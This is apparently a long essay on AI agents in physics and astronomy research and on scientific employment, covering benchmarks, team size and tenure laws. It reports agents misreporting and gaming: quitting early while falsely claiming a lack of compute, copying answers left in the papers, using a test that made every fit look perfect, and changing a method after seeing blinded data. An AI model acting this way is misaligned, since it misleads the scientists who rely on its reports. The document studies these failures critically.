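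Two results are more likely to agree when the uncertainty is large. In the CMS analysis, the agents measured how often Higgs bosons decay into pairs of tau particles, on a scale where 1 is the rate that theory predicts. They got 1.20 ± 1.13, while CMS published 1.01 ± 0.41. The two agree, but the agents' result is also compatible with no such decays. Much of the extra uncertainty came from having only part of the original data, so a human analyst with the same files would have faced the same problem.

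The agents' first answer in that analysis was 0.34. They had already measured one background but failed to use the measurement, and instead let the background vary by an arbitrary 35%. Adding the measurement to the fit moved the answer to 1.20. They made this change after seeing the full data, which is a concern because researchers hide the data to avoid changing the method when they dislike the answer. The new method was better, and the change in the answer was smaller than the uncertainty, but a human reviewer would still want to know whether the agents would have looked as hard for a mistake if the first answer had been 1.

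Another analysis maps how sprays of particles branch after a Z boson decays, which Moreno and colleagues believe nobody had measured in electron–positron collisions before. They call it a candidate measurement for others to check, because there is no earlier result to compare it with. A first draft included the claim that the data ruled out the standard simulations with high significance. The reviewing agents traced that claim to a careless treatment of the uncertainties and forced a correction.

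Each analysis took about ten hours on a subscription costing roughly $200 a month. A software engineer would recognise the weaknesses. The agents often diagnosed a problem correctly but listed it as a limitation instead of fixing it. At one stage they used a faulty test that made every fit look nearly perfect. They also relied on outdated knowledge of software packages, ignored instructions buried in long documents, and produced some figures that made no sense. Moreno and colleagues did not vet every analysis as they would their own published work. They ran the Higgs analysis only once with each of two other models, which is too little testing to show how often the system fails. One of these models, Claude Fable 5, gave a negative best estimate, though it was still consistent with theory.

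### From colliders to telescopes

Much of this should carry over to astronomy, where researchers also spend their days turning large archives of data into a few numbers and often publish the data and code. In a talk at Rutgers University, Yuan-Sen Ting, an astronomer at Ohio State University, described measuring the strength of dark lines in stars' spectra, which reveal what the stars contain. Students and postdocs have traditionally done this partly by hand, because a program cannot easily tell two overlapping lines from one line and some noise. Ting once hired a very experienced postdoc to do this for a few hundred spectra, and it took six months. An agent later repeated the work in a few hours for about $100, with consistent results.

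Before that could happen, Ting's group had to rewrite the relevant parts of IRAF, an old astronomy program, so that an agent could operate it. Ting said that big technology companies have little interest in adapting astronomers' specialised tools. So the project that removed half a year of work measuring spectra also created work for someone who understood the software.

The particle physics agents also had to use packages that physicists and engineers had developed over many years for reading the data and running the statistical fits. The agents replaced the code that a student writes on top of those packages, which is the most repetitive part. The experiment did not test whether agents could maintain the packages, which is closer to the work of a research software engineer. The agents tended to write quick workarounds when a package needed updating, which suggests that they would not have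 maintained the packages especially well.

Simulation codes are even further away. An analyst of ALEPH data can follow dozens of published examples, whereas someone writing a new gravity solver may have none. Particle physics also has unusually strict procedures, which the MIT group could write down for its agents. Many astronomy groups have no such procedures and would have to write their own first. Hiding the data until the method is final is also less common in astronomy.

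### Can agents reproduce astrophysics papers?

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a test made for astrophysics, includes a piece of Abacus. Astronomers split 20 published papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by one of the paper's authors. The agent gets the data and the paper with its key numbers removed, and has up to six hours to write the code and recover the numbers. It passes a task only if every number falls within the tolerance the author set.

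The tasks would take an expert anywhere from a few minutes to several weeks. In one of the easiest, the agent counts the stars in a Gaia space telescope catalogue that meet four conditions, and the answer is 864,268. In one of the hardest, it rebuilds Abacus's gravity calculation and compares it with Ewald summation, and the correct answer is a typical error of about one part in 90,000. This requires writing the solver and testing it, which are two of the central tasks in a simulation author's job.

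The best of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 22%. Its score rose to 39% when Ye and colleagues counted only its best attempts, so it could do many tasks that it did not do reliably.

Some agents stopped early, often reporting a lack of computing power when that was not the real obstacle. Even Sonnet 4.5 typically stopped after 40 minutes of the six hours allowed. Other agents replaced the paper's method with a simpler one, wrote programs that were too slow or used too much memory, or failed to read old file formats. When the developers left the key numbers in the papers, some agents copied them instead of doing the calculation, and their scores rose by 15 to 20 percentage points or more.

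The scores also understate what the models could do. In the blog post *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench* (christine8888, 2025), the project's lead author explains that one early mistake can make every later number in a paper wrong. An agent may therefore write mostly sound code and still fail most of the tasks. Such code could save a great deal of time for a scientist who can spot and correct the mistake.

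### Scores since 2025

The published scores are for models at least a year old. Anyone can test a newer agent with Harbor's *replicationbench*, a repackaged version of the test with 90 tasks. Several related tests also give an idea of how much agents have improved.

Agents are most dependable when the code already exists. In Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard*, an agent is given a paper's original code and has to get it running and reproduce the results. The organisers declared the test solved after Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, did far better than earlier systems. Research software engineers often have to install other people's programs and work out why they fail, and much of that work no longer needs an engineer.

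Writing the code from the paper alone is harder. In March 2026, *PRBench* (2026) tested this on physics papers. The best agent, using GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall, and no agent reproduced any paper from beginning to end. The agents generally understood the methods, but their programs produced the wrong numbers. By October, GPT-6 Astra was scoring 59% on *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers several disciplines. It passed the 90% threshold for a complete reproduction on 13 of the 93 papers. Average scores ranged from 34% for papers on radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science, so a single figure for "scientific coding" would mislead people in most fields.

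These two tests used different papers and marking schemes, so the rise from 34% to 59% does not measure progress. A better measure is the set of 70 scientific workflows that Terminal-Bench released in August, which includes simulations, model fitting and sensor calibration. Claude Opus 5 came first with 30.0%. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and reported a score of 52.6%, against 24.7% for Fable 5, according to *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* (Buntz, 2026).

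The low starting scores were partly deliberate, because the organisers had rejected tasks that the summer's best models could already do easily. Even so, the doubling between two versions of the same model is striking, and an engineer who decided in August that agents could not yet do the job would have had good reason to check again in September.

### Why scientific code is hard to check

Commercial programmers often have automatic tests that new code must pass, and an agent can keep revising the code until it passes. Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* that physics rarely offers such a check. A physical model is usually an approximation, and whether it is good enough depends on measurements and judgment. Real data also contain noise and instrument quirks that nobody has told the agent about.

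Simulation authors do have some tests of this kind, such as comparison with Ewald summation. But a code can pass every known test and still go wrong on the new problem it was written for. This may be why agents look better in coding demonstrations than in research. In the projects that You and colleagues set, agents failed more often through loose reasoning than through errors in carrying out the work.

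An expert who examined an attempt at one *ReplicationBench* paper found that the agent, while fitting bright lines in a galaxy's spectrum, had chosen a range of wavelengths that left some of those lines out. The program ran, but the resulting measure of the fit's quality was meaningless. The lead author, christine8888, found that agents often noted their shortcuts in code comments, which makes the crudest ones easy to catch. But there were also "plenty of errors that fly completely over my head". If the person who organised the test could not see them, an astronomer in another specialty probably would not either.

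AI can do some of this checking. Reed and colleagues recommend giving results to a separate agent that has not seen the first one's reasoning, preferably one based on a different model. They also suggest fixing the measure of success in advance so that an agent cannot change it. The reviewers in the MIT study show that such arrangements catch real mistakes. A person who knows what the program should do is still needed, and Moreno and colleagues insist that physicists keep learning to program well enough to read an agent's code. That may be difficult if students no longer write much code themselves.

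### Jobs for young developers

The best evidence that AI may already be reducing employment among programmers comes from outside science. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University published a study of records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20%, with no similar fall among older developers. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after the researchers allowed for changes that affected each firm as a whole.

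The pattern by age is consistent with AI replacing the knowledge graduates bring from their courses but not the knowledge people gain on the job. However, late 2022 was an unusual starting point because technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, interest rates were rising, and a change in American tax law had made software development more expensive. Allowing for changes at each firm removes some of these effects, but not all, because a firm that needs to save money may cut its most junior programmers first.

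The decline is also harder to attribute to AI alone because it began when chatbots could write short pieces of code but could not carry out a project. The Budget Lab at Yale University reported in October 2025 that it had seen no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. This is consistent with the Stanford result, since young developers are too small a group to affect national totals much. Neither study covers the agents of 2026, which can do far more of a developer's job.

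Research software engineers may not follow the same path. Many depend on grants, so cuts to American science funding could eliminate their posts regardless of AI. Universities are also under less pressure than companies to cut staff as soon as a cheaper method appears. But the two job markets are connected, so if companies hire fewer junior developers, more junior developers will apply for university posts, and astronomers who leave research will find it harder to get the technology jobs that many have relied on. Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that the programming experience students gain in particle physics could become less valuable to industry, a question they describe as hotly debated.

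### Fewer programmers or more software

Cheaper code could lead universities to employ fewer people to write it, or to want much more of it. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and the other half on design, testing and working with users. If agents wrote all the code and nobody had to check it, the engineer could serve twice as many projects, and a university that wanted the same amount of software would need half as many engineers. If checking the agents' code took up half of the time saved, each engineer could serve only a third more projects, and demand would need to grow by a third to keep everyone employed.

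Growth on that scale is easy to imagine. Moreno and colleagues say that existing data from the Large Hadron Collider would allow thousands of measurements that nobody has had time to make. Older experiments have left large archives, but few working physicists still know how to use the software for them. Astronomers are also building agent systems. *MAASAI* (2026) describes one for analysing astronomical data and lists several others. One of these is AI Cosmologist, whose agents plan an analysis, write and run the code, and interpret the results. Each system needs someone to connect it to the field's tools and keep it working as the models change.

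More software does not necessarily require more software engineers, though. Reed and colleagues at the University of Maryland tried agents on six of their own projects. Using a framework of 26 written procedures that the physicists had developed, the agents produced a waveguide design ready for manufacture, got an uncalibrated spectrometer working, and wrote a program that reconstructs the magnetic state of an array of 2,178 tiny islands. A laboratory that once needed a programmer for such work might now produce more software without one.

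The risk therefore depends on what the software is for. Agents are best at writing programs that a scientist has already specified and that one group will use once, and the scientist can often judge the result directly. An error in a shared simulation code or a telescope pipeline can spread into hundreds of papers by people who have never read the code. Observatories and large collaborations therefore have a strong reason to keep paying someone to understand these programs, even if agents write nearly all the new code.

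That protects people who already have this understanding more than those who hope to acquire it. The developers of Enzo and Gadget know why their codes make the approximations they do, and agents let them try new ones faster. Newcomers traditionally joined such projects by fixing small bugs, writing analysis scripts and answering users' simpler questions. Agents can now do much of that, so project leaders who want successors may have to hire people before there is enough work for them.

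## Theorists and collaborators valued for one technical skill

Theorists known for difficult calculations are in a similar position to people known for writing code. *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* claims that physics used to reward raw technical brilliance, such as solving differential equations in one's head, and that AI has cancelled this advantage. It says the people who do well now can divide up a problem and manage the agents that work on the pieces. It also claims that small collaborations will shrink, because scientists used to invite a co-author to supply one skill they lacked, and a model can now supply it.

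The essay attributes the second claim to Kipping but does not attribute the first to anyone. Three problems that scientists gave to AI in early 2026 help test the first claim.

### An integral, a galaxy and a black hole

Kipping's integral is the simplest case. An integral can be pictured as the area under a curve, and solving it means finding a formula for that area. The essay does not give the integral, but an easier one shows the kind of step involved. Replacing x² with a new variable u turns the area under x·e^(x²) between 0 and 1 into half the area under e^u over the same range, which is (e − 1)/2, or about 0.859.

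Somebody who would never have thought of that substitution can still check the result. Cutting the area into ten strips and adding them up gives about 0.856, and thinner strips bring the total closer to 0.859. Mathematica solves this example easily but could not solve Kipping's integral, which ChatGPT 5.2 solved with a longer chain of substitutions. That result can be checked in the same simple way. The essay raises the worry that several models might agree on a wrong integral because they learned the same flawed approximation. Adding up strips addresses this because it does not depend on what any model has learned.

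Agentic AI threatens the colleague everyone used to ask for help with integrals, because solving them took rare skill but the answers are easy to check. Theorists do other work that is hard to do but easy to check. Krohn describes on the podcast *Super Data Science* how GPT-5.2 Pro reduced an expression with 32 variables to a single line while working on the gluon formula. The problem had held up a team from four institutions, including the Institute for Advanced Study, for months.

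Alyssa Goodman wanted to know how the spiral arms of a distant galaxy were moving. According to Sokol, the spin and geometry of our own Galaxy had added other patterns to the measurements, so Goodman had to separate them. The usual approach is to describe each pattern with an equation, adjust the equations until their sum matches the data, and subtract the unwanted patterns. But a good match does not guarantee a correct separation. If the total is 30, for example, 20 plus 10 fits as well as 25 plus 5.

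Researchers could check such a method by simulating a galaxy whose arms move in a known way, adding the unwanted patterns, and seeing whether the method recovers the right motion. This takes more judgment than checking an integral, because the simulated data must resemble the real data in all the relevant ways. Goodman told Sokol the result was the best map of spiral-arm motion ever made, "by a factor of 100". Sokol does not describe how the group tested ChatGPT's solution, so the planned papers will be better evidence of its quality than the fact that ChatGPT produced it in a few minutes.

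Cecilia Garraffo's problem was to find an exact formula for the shape of spacetime around a rotating black hole in Einstein-Gauss-Bonnet gravity, which adds terms to Einstein's equations and makes them harder to solve. Even in Einstein's own theory, the rotating case took decades. Karl Schwarzschild found the formula for a non-rotating black hole within months of the theory's completion in 1915, but Roy Kerr did not find the rotating version until 1963. Garraffo saw the problem as practice, because a method that solved it might also work for other rivals to Einstein's theory and make those theories easier to test.

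Garraffo had already trained a neural network to produce an approximate numerical solution, but the network could not turn it into a formula. She then tried Claude and ChatGPT, and both failed. A correct formula would have been easy to recognise, because anyone with suitable software could put it into the equations and see whether the two sides matched. Without the extra terms, it should also reduce to Kerr's formula, and its values should agree with those from the neural network.

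A problem can therefore be hard for AI even when its answer is easy to check. Kipping's integral needed a clever combination of familiar steps, but Garraffo's black hole may need a new idea, as Kerr's did. A compact formula for Garraffo's black hole may not exist, in which case no theorist could have found it either.

### How long the failure will count

Garraffo told Sokol about the failed attempt in spring 2026, and AI's record in mathematics has changed a great deal since. In July, Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2026), a podcast recorded at the International Congress of Mathematicians, said that AI had solved a few problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. Much larger results followed in the autumn.

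The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous prize problem is whether a smooth flow can ever break down. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had found a solution in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the same can happen without an outside force. That month AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out.

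OpenAI's agents worked for a combined 880,000 hours, or about a century, while Garraffo had a series of exchanges with publicly available models. Her experience is good evidence of what a theorist could get from a chatbot that spring, but we can't infer much from it about what the best systems could do with her problem now. Mathematicians can also have a computer check every step of a proof, which lets agents try many approaches and discard the bad ones. Garraffo's problem has a similarly strict test, so agents might be expected to catch up in this sort of physics. Physics as a whole has moved more slowly, and the open problems that Ansari and colleagues gave to agents remain at least partly unsolved.

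Most theorists build their careers on problems smaller than the famous ones, and these may matter more for jobs. In August, an anonymous junior academic in theoretical computer science sent a question about this to the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, Mindscape (2026). An OpenAI model had recently solved the Erdős unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. The academic wrote that models could already solve the questions usually given to undergraduates and new graduate students. The academic expected them to soon solve the "run of the mill" problems that sustain an ordinary research career, and asked whether the same was happening in theoretical physics.

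The evidence here is one listener's worry, but the reasoning is sound. A theorist who publishes several competent calculations a year has more to fear than one who occasionally has an important idea, because AI has made competent calculation much easier.

### Whether managing agents is a safer skill

The first claim also predicts that people who can divide up problems will replace the technically brilliant. This was a fair description of early 2026, when the lead professor had needed long practice to get good results. But models are learning to divide up problems too. GPT, Gemini and Claude drew up the 102-task plan for Schwartz's paper. Briefing OpenAI's 10,000 agents one by one over the 88 hours would have left a person about 32 seconds for each. A scientist who gives up mathematics to specialise in managing agents may be choosing a skill that AI also threatens.

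Technical skill has also kept some of its value. Garraffo recognized the problems in Claude's paper on the rotating black hole because she began as a pen-and-paper theorist working on alternatives to Einstein's gravity. Like Schwartz, she used her technical skill to judge a calculation rather than produce one. This work may support fewer careers, however, because one expert can judge the output of many agents when the checks are quick.

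According to the DEV Community essay, Kipping said that his strength had always been creativity rather than technical skill, and that AI amplifies it. If he is right, AI makes the largest difference to people with good ideas who previously needed a collaborator with the technical skill to carry them out.

### Co-authors invited for one calculation

The essay lists three typical reasons for inviting an extra co-author: to do a particular calculation, to check whether a result is sensible, and to write code in an unfamiliar library. It suggests there is little reason to invite a colleague for a computation that Claude can do in ten minutes. Kipping expects groups of two or three people to survive if each member is irreplaceable, with agents doing the rest of the work.

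In his own work on TARS, a proposal to launch small probes using sunlight, Kipping used AI to get the properties of graphene, data on how well materials reflect light, and an analysis of mechanical stress. An astronomer might once have asked a materials scientist or an engineer for this help, and that person might have become a co-author. Kipping also publishes papers alone, which is unusual in his field.

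Many people are on author lists for reasons that AI does not affect, such as building the instrument, collecting the data or winning the telescope time. Kipping's forecast is about small groups, but these write a large share of the literature. *Astrophysics Wrapped 2025* (Lewis, Shah and Alfred, 2026) counted every new paper posted to arXiv's astrophysics section in 2025. The average paper had 10 authors, but 53.6% of papers had five or fewer.

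The average number of authors per paper is a poor measure of the change Kipping expects. Suppose one paper in ten has 100 authors and the other nine have three each, for an average of 12.7. If AI replaces one author on each of the nine small papers, those teams lose a third of their members, but the average falls only to 11.8.

### The *Nature* study of AI and team size

The most prominent evidence on team size comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* was published in *Nature* in January 2026. They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six sciences, including physics. A language model identified 310,957 papers that used AI, based on their titles and abstracts.

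| Average per paper | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior scientists | 2.89 | 1.99 | −31% |
| Established scientists | 4.01 | 3.58 | −11% |
| Whole team | 6.90 | 5.57 | −19% |

Junior scientists account for about two-thirds of the difference in team size. Hao and colleagues define a junior scientist as someone who has not yet led a project, and they treat the last author on a paper as its leader. The category therefore includes most students and postdocs, but also older researchers who have never been last author.

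The table compares papers that used AI with papers that did not, so it does not show that teams shrank after they adopted AI. The two groups may differ in other ways. For example, a physicist who applies a neural network to existing data needs fewer people than one who runs a new experiment, and would need fewer even without the neural network. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

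The study also mostly covers older kinds of AI, such as support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and convolutional neural networks, which are often used on images. Only the papers from 2023 onwards come from the period of ChatGPT and its successors, and Hao and colleagues call their analysis of that period preliminary. The study barely covers agents of the kind the lead professor uses. It would count a theorist who had ChatGPT solve an integral only if the paper's title or abstract suggested that the research used AI.

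Junior scientists who used AI were 13.64% more likely than those who didn't to go on to lead a project, and they did so 1.37 years earlier on average. Ambitious or well-supported people may have been quicker to adopt AI, which would explain some of this. But the finding makes it hard to use the study as proof that AI harms junior scientists in general. Teams could end up with fewer places but faster promotion for those who get one, or the type of research could explain both results.

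### Are more astronomers working alone?

Single-author papers offer a more direct test, because losing a co-author makes a team smaller. In astronomy, they fell from 40% of papers in 1974 to 13% in 1999, according to *Demographic and Citation Trends in Astrophysical Journal papers and Preprints*. *Astronomy's Greatest Hits* (2010) cites a figure of 10.3% for the four main journals in 2005, and Henneken (2012), in *Publication Trends in Astronomy*, found that the decline was steeper than in physics journals. Lewis and colleagues counted 1,330 single-author papers among 18,660 in 2025, or about 7%. These counts cover different sets of papers, but together they show a clear decline.

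*Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (Knödlseder, 2026) also shows that a growing number of astronomers shared each paper. Between 1975 and 2025, the number of people publishing in astronomy grew by 4.3% a year, while the number of papers grew by only 2.0%.

Astronomers had already taken up AI widely by the end of that period. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) searched for words that language models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "pivotal". They estimate that 54% of astrophysics papers from 2025 show signs of AI writing, though the figure depends heavily on how common those words would have become without AI. Yet single-author papers remained rare. This is not very surprising, because almost all the authors who disclosed using AI said they used it for grammar, clarity or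 other language editing, which does not replace a colleague who does the calculations.

*Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) analysed publications in 26 fields up to 2025. In 23 of them, the decline in single-author papers slowed, stopped or reversed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Physics and astronomy, which Matsui treats as one field, was among the three exceptions, and its trend essentially did not change. Matsui suggests this is because much of its research depends on large instruments.

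When people did begin to write alone, their papers stayed close to their earlier co-authored work but covered a narrower range. Single-author papers also shifted towards computational topics. Kipping's account predicts this, because a scientist who has replaced a co-author with AI should carry on with the part of the shared work that AI can help with, not move to a new subject. However, Matsui did not observe how anybody used AI, and other changes in late 2022, such as the end of pandemic-era publishing, may have contributed. The wider evidence is mixed. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) cites one study that found smaller teams among authors who are not native English speakers, and another that found resources for AI shifting towards larger teams.

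Alsudais (2026) found in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* that single-author papers fell from 20.6% of arXiv submissions in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024, then edged up to 11.2% in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 they reached 17.0%, up from 11.1% a year earlier. The rise occurred in all eight of arXiv's main categories. In physics, which includes astronomy, the share rose by only 0.09 percentage points in 2025, but by 2.08 points between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

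That timing reconciles the two studies, because Matsui's data stop just before the rise in physics becomes noticeable. The timing also fits the idea that agents, which can carry out a whole calculation, made more difference than chatbots that mainly helped with writing. But Alsudais did not test whether AI was the cause, and there is no separate figure for astronomy.

Even if AI caused the rise in single-author papers, collaborations may not be shrinking. ArXiv received 3,064 more single-author papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but also 9,576 more papers with several authors. Some of the new lone authors may be scientists who used to work in teams. Others may be people from outside the profession who never had co-authors, like those whose submissions Vishniac saw rising at the AAS journals. Following the same astronomers from 2024 to 2026 would show which group is larger.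 Data from October onwards will be harder to interpret, because arXiv's limit on submissions affects people who work alone more than teams.

A specialist who is no longer invited to do one calculation loses publications and contacts, though not immediately a salary. The loss is greatest for people without a permanent job, who need both the publications and the contacts. Someone who contributes data, telescope access or the original idea is much harder to leave out.

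The lead author may also lose a check on the paper, because a co-author brought in for one calculation could notice errors in the rest. A second model is an imperfect substitute because it may miss the same errors as the first, as Schwartz found.

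## Tenured professors

*The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* calls tenured professors "relatively safe", although the 90% estimate in accounts of the Princeton meeting described a senior professor's own work. If the estimate is right, their exposure is high, but their risk of displacement is low because a university cannot normally end a tenured appointment just because a machine does the work more cheaply. A tenured professor can lose every invitation to do calculations for other people's papers and still keep the salary, while a postdoc with the same skills loses the job when the contract runs out.

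The essay overstates this protection when it claims that a university would have to dissolve itself to dismiss its tenured staff, whom it compares to captains going down with their ships. Universities have several less drastic options.

### How tenure can end

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) has published model rules on tenure since 1957. *Academic Freedom, Tenure, and Program Discontinuance* (DeCesare, 2026) lists the three grounds for dismissal that the AAUP accepts: adequate cause, financial exigency, and the closure of a programme or department for educational reasons.

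AAUP's *Recommended Institutional Regulations on Academic Freedom and Tenure* sets strict conditions for ending a tenured appointment for adequate cause, financial exigency or programme closure. Adequate cause, which covers misconduct and incompetence, must relate directly to a person's fitness as a teacher or researcher, and the university must prove it with clear and convincing evidence. An agent's ability to do the same calculations does not make a professor unfit. Financial exigency means a crisis that threatens the academic integrity of the whole institution and has no milder remedy. To close a programme, a university needs long-term educational reasons, which the faculty should mainly determine, and it must try to find the professor another suitable position.

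Under the rules, universities in a financial crisis also should not dismiss a tenured professor while keeping an untenured one, except in extraordinary circumstances. Early-career researchers therefore face the first cuts, regardless of what AI can do.

Tenure protects professors, but it doesn't require a university to replace them when they retire. A university that expects agents to do more of its research can leave those positions empty. Nobody loses a job, but postdocs have fewer permanent posts to apply for.

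### Changes in American states

The AAUP's rules are only recommendations, and several states made it easier to dismiss tenured professors at public universities in 2025 and 2026. Most of them used post-tenure review, a regular assessment that can end in dismissal. *Section 3345.453* of the Ohio Revised Code (2025) requires a review when a professor falls below expectations in the same category in at least two of three consecutive years. The university may then dismiss the professor "regardless of tenure status". According to the American Historical Association's *AHA Advocacy Guide*, North Dakota introduced reviews every five years in 2025, and Kentucky introduced assessments every four years.

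The Alabama Legislature's *HB580* (2026), in force since 1 October, requires a review of tenured professors at least every six years. Alabama Daily News reports that the law exempts Auburn University and the University of Alabama System, whose boards draw their authority from the state constitution. Both adopted reviews anyway. Greenberg's *Tenured Auburn Faculty Must Undergo Review Every 6 Years* (2026) reports that Auburn's trustees approved theirs on 20 November, and that the university must begin dismissal proceedings against anyone rated "unsatisfactory".

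Kentucky went further in April 2026, when legislators overrode the governor's veto of a second law. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to employment at public postsecondary education institutions* lets a university remove professors because a programme has low enrolment or a department's revenue does not match its costs. Neither reason would be enough under the AAUP's rules. The university must give 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. Higher Ed Dive reports that Governor Andy Beshear feared universities would use the law to target professors for their politics, while its sponsor, Aaron Thompson, called the law a tool for managing public money well.

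Scholars at Risk (2026), a group that monitors attacks on academic freedom, reports that a Tennessee law now lets a university's chief executive or chief academic officer dismiss a tenured professor over alleged misconduct, but does not define misconduct.

Sources disagree about whether Oklahoma's February 2026 executive order requires regional universities and community colleges to end tenure for new hires. The American Historical Association describes the order as abolishing it, and the Oklahoma Governor's Office's *Governor Stitt Issues Executive Orders to Boost Outcomes, Accountability in Higher Education* says that the reform "instructs" these institutions to phase out new tenure. But KGOU's *Stitt executive order addresses Oklahoma university degree programs, tenures* (2026) reports that the order only "encourages" the state regents, who set tenure policy, to make the change. Research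 universities may keep tenure, and the University of Oklahoma (2026) told its faculty four days later that it would continue to award it.

The new powers may also have less effect than their wording suggests. Utah has required post-tenure reviews since 2024. Quinn (2026), in *Utah Legislative Audit Suggests Reducing Tenure Protections*, reports that state auditors examined 666 performance reviews and found only eight that called for better teaching, excluding one university that had not followed the law. The auditors thought the reviews were too lenient and asked legislators to consider a simpler dismissal process.

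AI does not appear in the Ohio, Kentucky or Alabama provisions, and the public arguments have been about money, politics and poor performance. AI could still affect tenured staff through the new rules. If most of a department uses agents to publish three times as much, a professor who refuses to use them may start to fall below expectations. In Kentucky, a physics department that admits fewer students because agents do their projects could fail the enrolment test. Both examples are hypothetical. The laws cover only public institutions, so they do not apply to the Institute for Advanced Study.

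### How the lead professor worked

Job security also makes it easier to experiment. Like the lead professor, about a third of the people in the room had let agents control their email, files and servers. *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* compares this to root access, an administrator's unrestricted control over a computer. Kipping used AI in more limited ways, such as proofreading his papers, searching the literature, computing derivatives and explaining error messages, and did not consider himself a heavy user.

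If a chatbot makes a mistake, Kipping can ignore the wrong answer, but an agent that controls a server can act on its mistake, for example by overwriting a dataset before anybody notices. A senior professor's inbox is also likely to contain students' drafts, confidential references and other people's unpublished results, so when the lead professor decided that the loss of privacy did not matter, the decision affected people who had no say in it.

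According to the essay, people typically move from scepticism through disappointment, effort and surprise to trust, and finally give up control. It argues that they have less incentive to supervise models as the models improve. The main evidence is one professor's move from Cursor to Claude, but the reasoning is plausible. Someone who keeps checking because every tenth result contains a mistake will probably stop after a thousand results without one.

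The lead professor's answer was to have models check one another. How well this works depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses one error in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. But if half the errors each model misses are ones all three miss, about one in twenty gets through, fifty times as many. Adding a fourth model would hardly help. Some of the errors in Schwartz's project were of this shared kind.

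### Whether experience makes AI more useful

Professors have long experience assigning problems to other people and judging the results, which is close to what the lead professor did with agents. Rafael Martínez-Galarza of the Center for Astrophysics thinks that learning to code and supervise before agents arrived prepared him well to use them. When Sokol visited, Claude was helping him with shared code and a machine-learning model for solar physics. Experience may also help explain why Schwartz produced a publishable paper while the Arizona class produced unfinished drafts, although Schwartz also had better tools and more time.

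Part of this advantage may come from security rather than knowledge. The lead professor spent a lot of time on trial and error and paid for the subscriptions personally. At $300 a month, they would cost $3,600 a year, a lot for a student or postdoc. A postdoc with two years to produce papers also takes a bigger risk by spending months on tools that may not help.

The advantage may not last, either. *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* compares research with chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted games in which a person and a machine played as a team. For a time these teams beat machines playing alone, but by 2015, according to the essay, the machines were stronger without human help. Research differs from chess because somebody has to decide which questions are worth asking and what counts as a good answer. But if agents learn to do that too, a professor's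 experience will lose much of its value in research, though tenure will still protect the professor's salary.

Because of his experience, Martínez-Galarza is also tempted to prompt an AI instead of talking with students, and he admitted to Sokol that outside pressure to be more productive might push him that way. But he thinks it is more rewarding to spend months solving a problem with another person than minutes with even the best chatbot, and he sees no point in rushing to understand the universe if it means "a step back in the human experience". His students benefit from this preference, but it may not protect them if the pressure grows.

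### Simulated professors and students

*AI Cosplaying as Astrophysicists* (Huang, 2026) used simulated researchers. The study began as an April Fools' Day idea, but Huang carried it out seriously and published the code and data. A more direct test of the effect of experience would give real students and professors the same tasks, with and without AI.

Huang created 144 characters at four career stages, from new graduate student to senior professor. They also differed in how much they knew about AI and how willing they were to check its output. Each character did 18 short tasks, such as fixing a bug, summarising a revised draft or deriving a quantity. They did each task once alone and four times with AI, each time in a different style, from careful checking to near-total trust. A language model then marked all 12,960 attempts.

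In the main run, which used a small open model called Qwen3 8B, cautious use of AI made almost no difference to the overall score and raised the rate of severe failures by 1.1 percentage points. The rate rose most for derivations, by 6.5 points, and AI lowered derivation scores across the career stages. In one attempt, a character calculated that a black hole was shining at 560 times a theoretical limit on its brightness, when the correct figure was about half the limit. The character also said it had checked the formula and the units.

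The lack of a difference between the senior professor and the new student tells us little about whether seniority protects real people from AI's mistakes, because both characters were the same model with different instructions. The prompt gave the professor an expertise score of 0.82 and the student 0.28, but the score did not give the model more knowledge of physics or any memory of past mistakes. A difference between them would mostly have shown how the model portrays professors and students. The AI assistance was also imaginary. No second model supplied a draft, and the prompt told the character to behave as if it were working with AI.

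Huang repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model of similar size. This time, AI assistance improved the derivations in all four styles, so the most striking result of the first run had depended on the choice of model. In both runs, Huang also switched off the extended reasoning that many scientists now use. Huang says the study does not measure the productivity of human astrophysicists, and suggests comparing the simulations with small trials on real researchers. Until someone runs such trials, the experiences of people like Schwartz and Martínez-Galarza, though few, are better evidence about seniority.

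### Whether more answers will mean more scientists

Douglas Finkbeiner argued that every answer raises three more questions, which is a reason for optimism whether or not a scientist has tenure. On the panel that Pattison covered, he called it "entirely possible" that human curiosity has no limit, in which case science would need more people as AI speeds it up. Finkbeiner was then on leave at Anthropic, which sells the agents that many scientists use and benefits if universities see AI as a source of jobs. He also had a Harvard professorship to return to, so his own job was not at risk. Neither fact makes his argument wrong.

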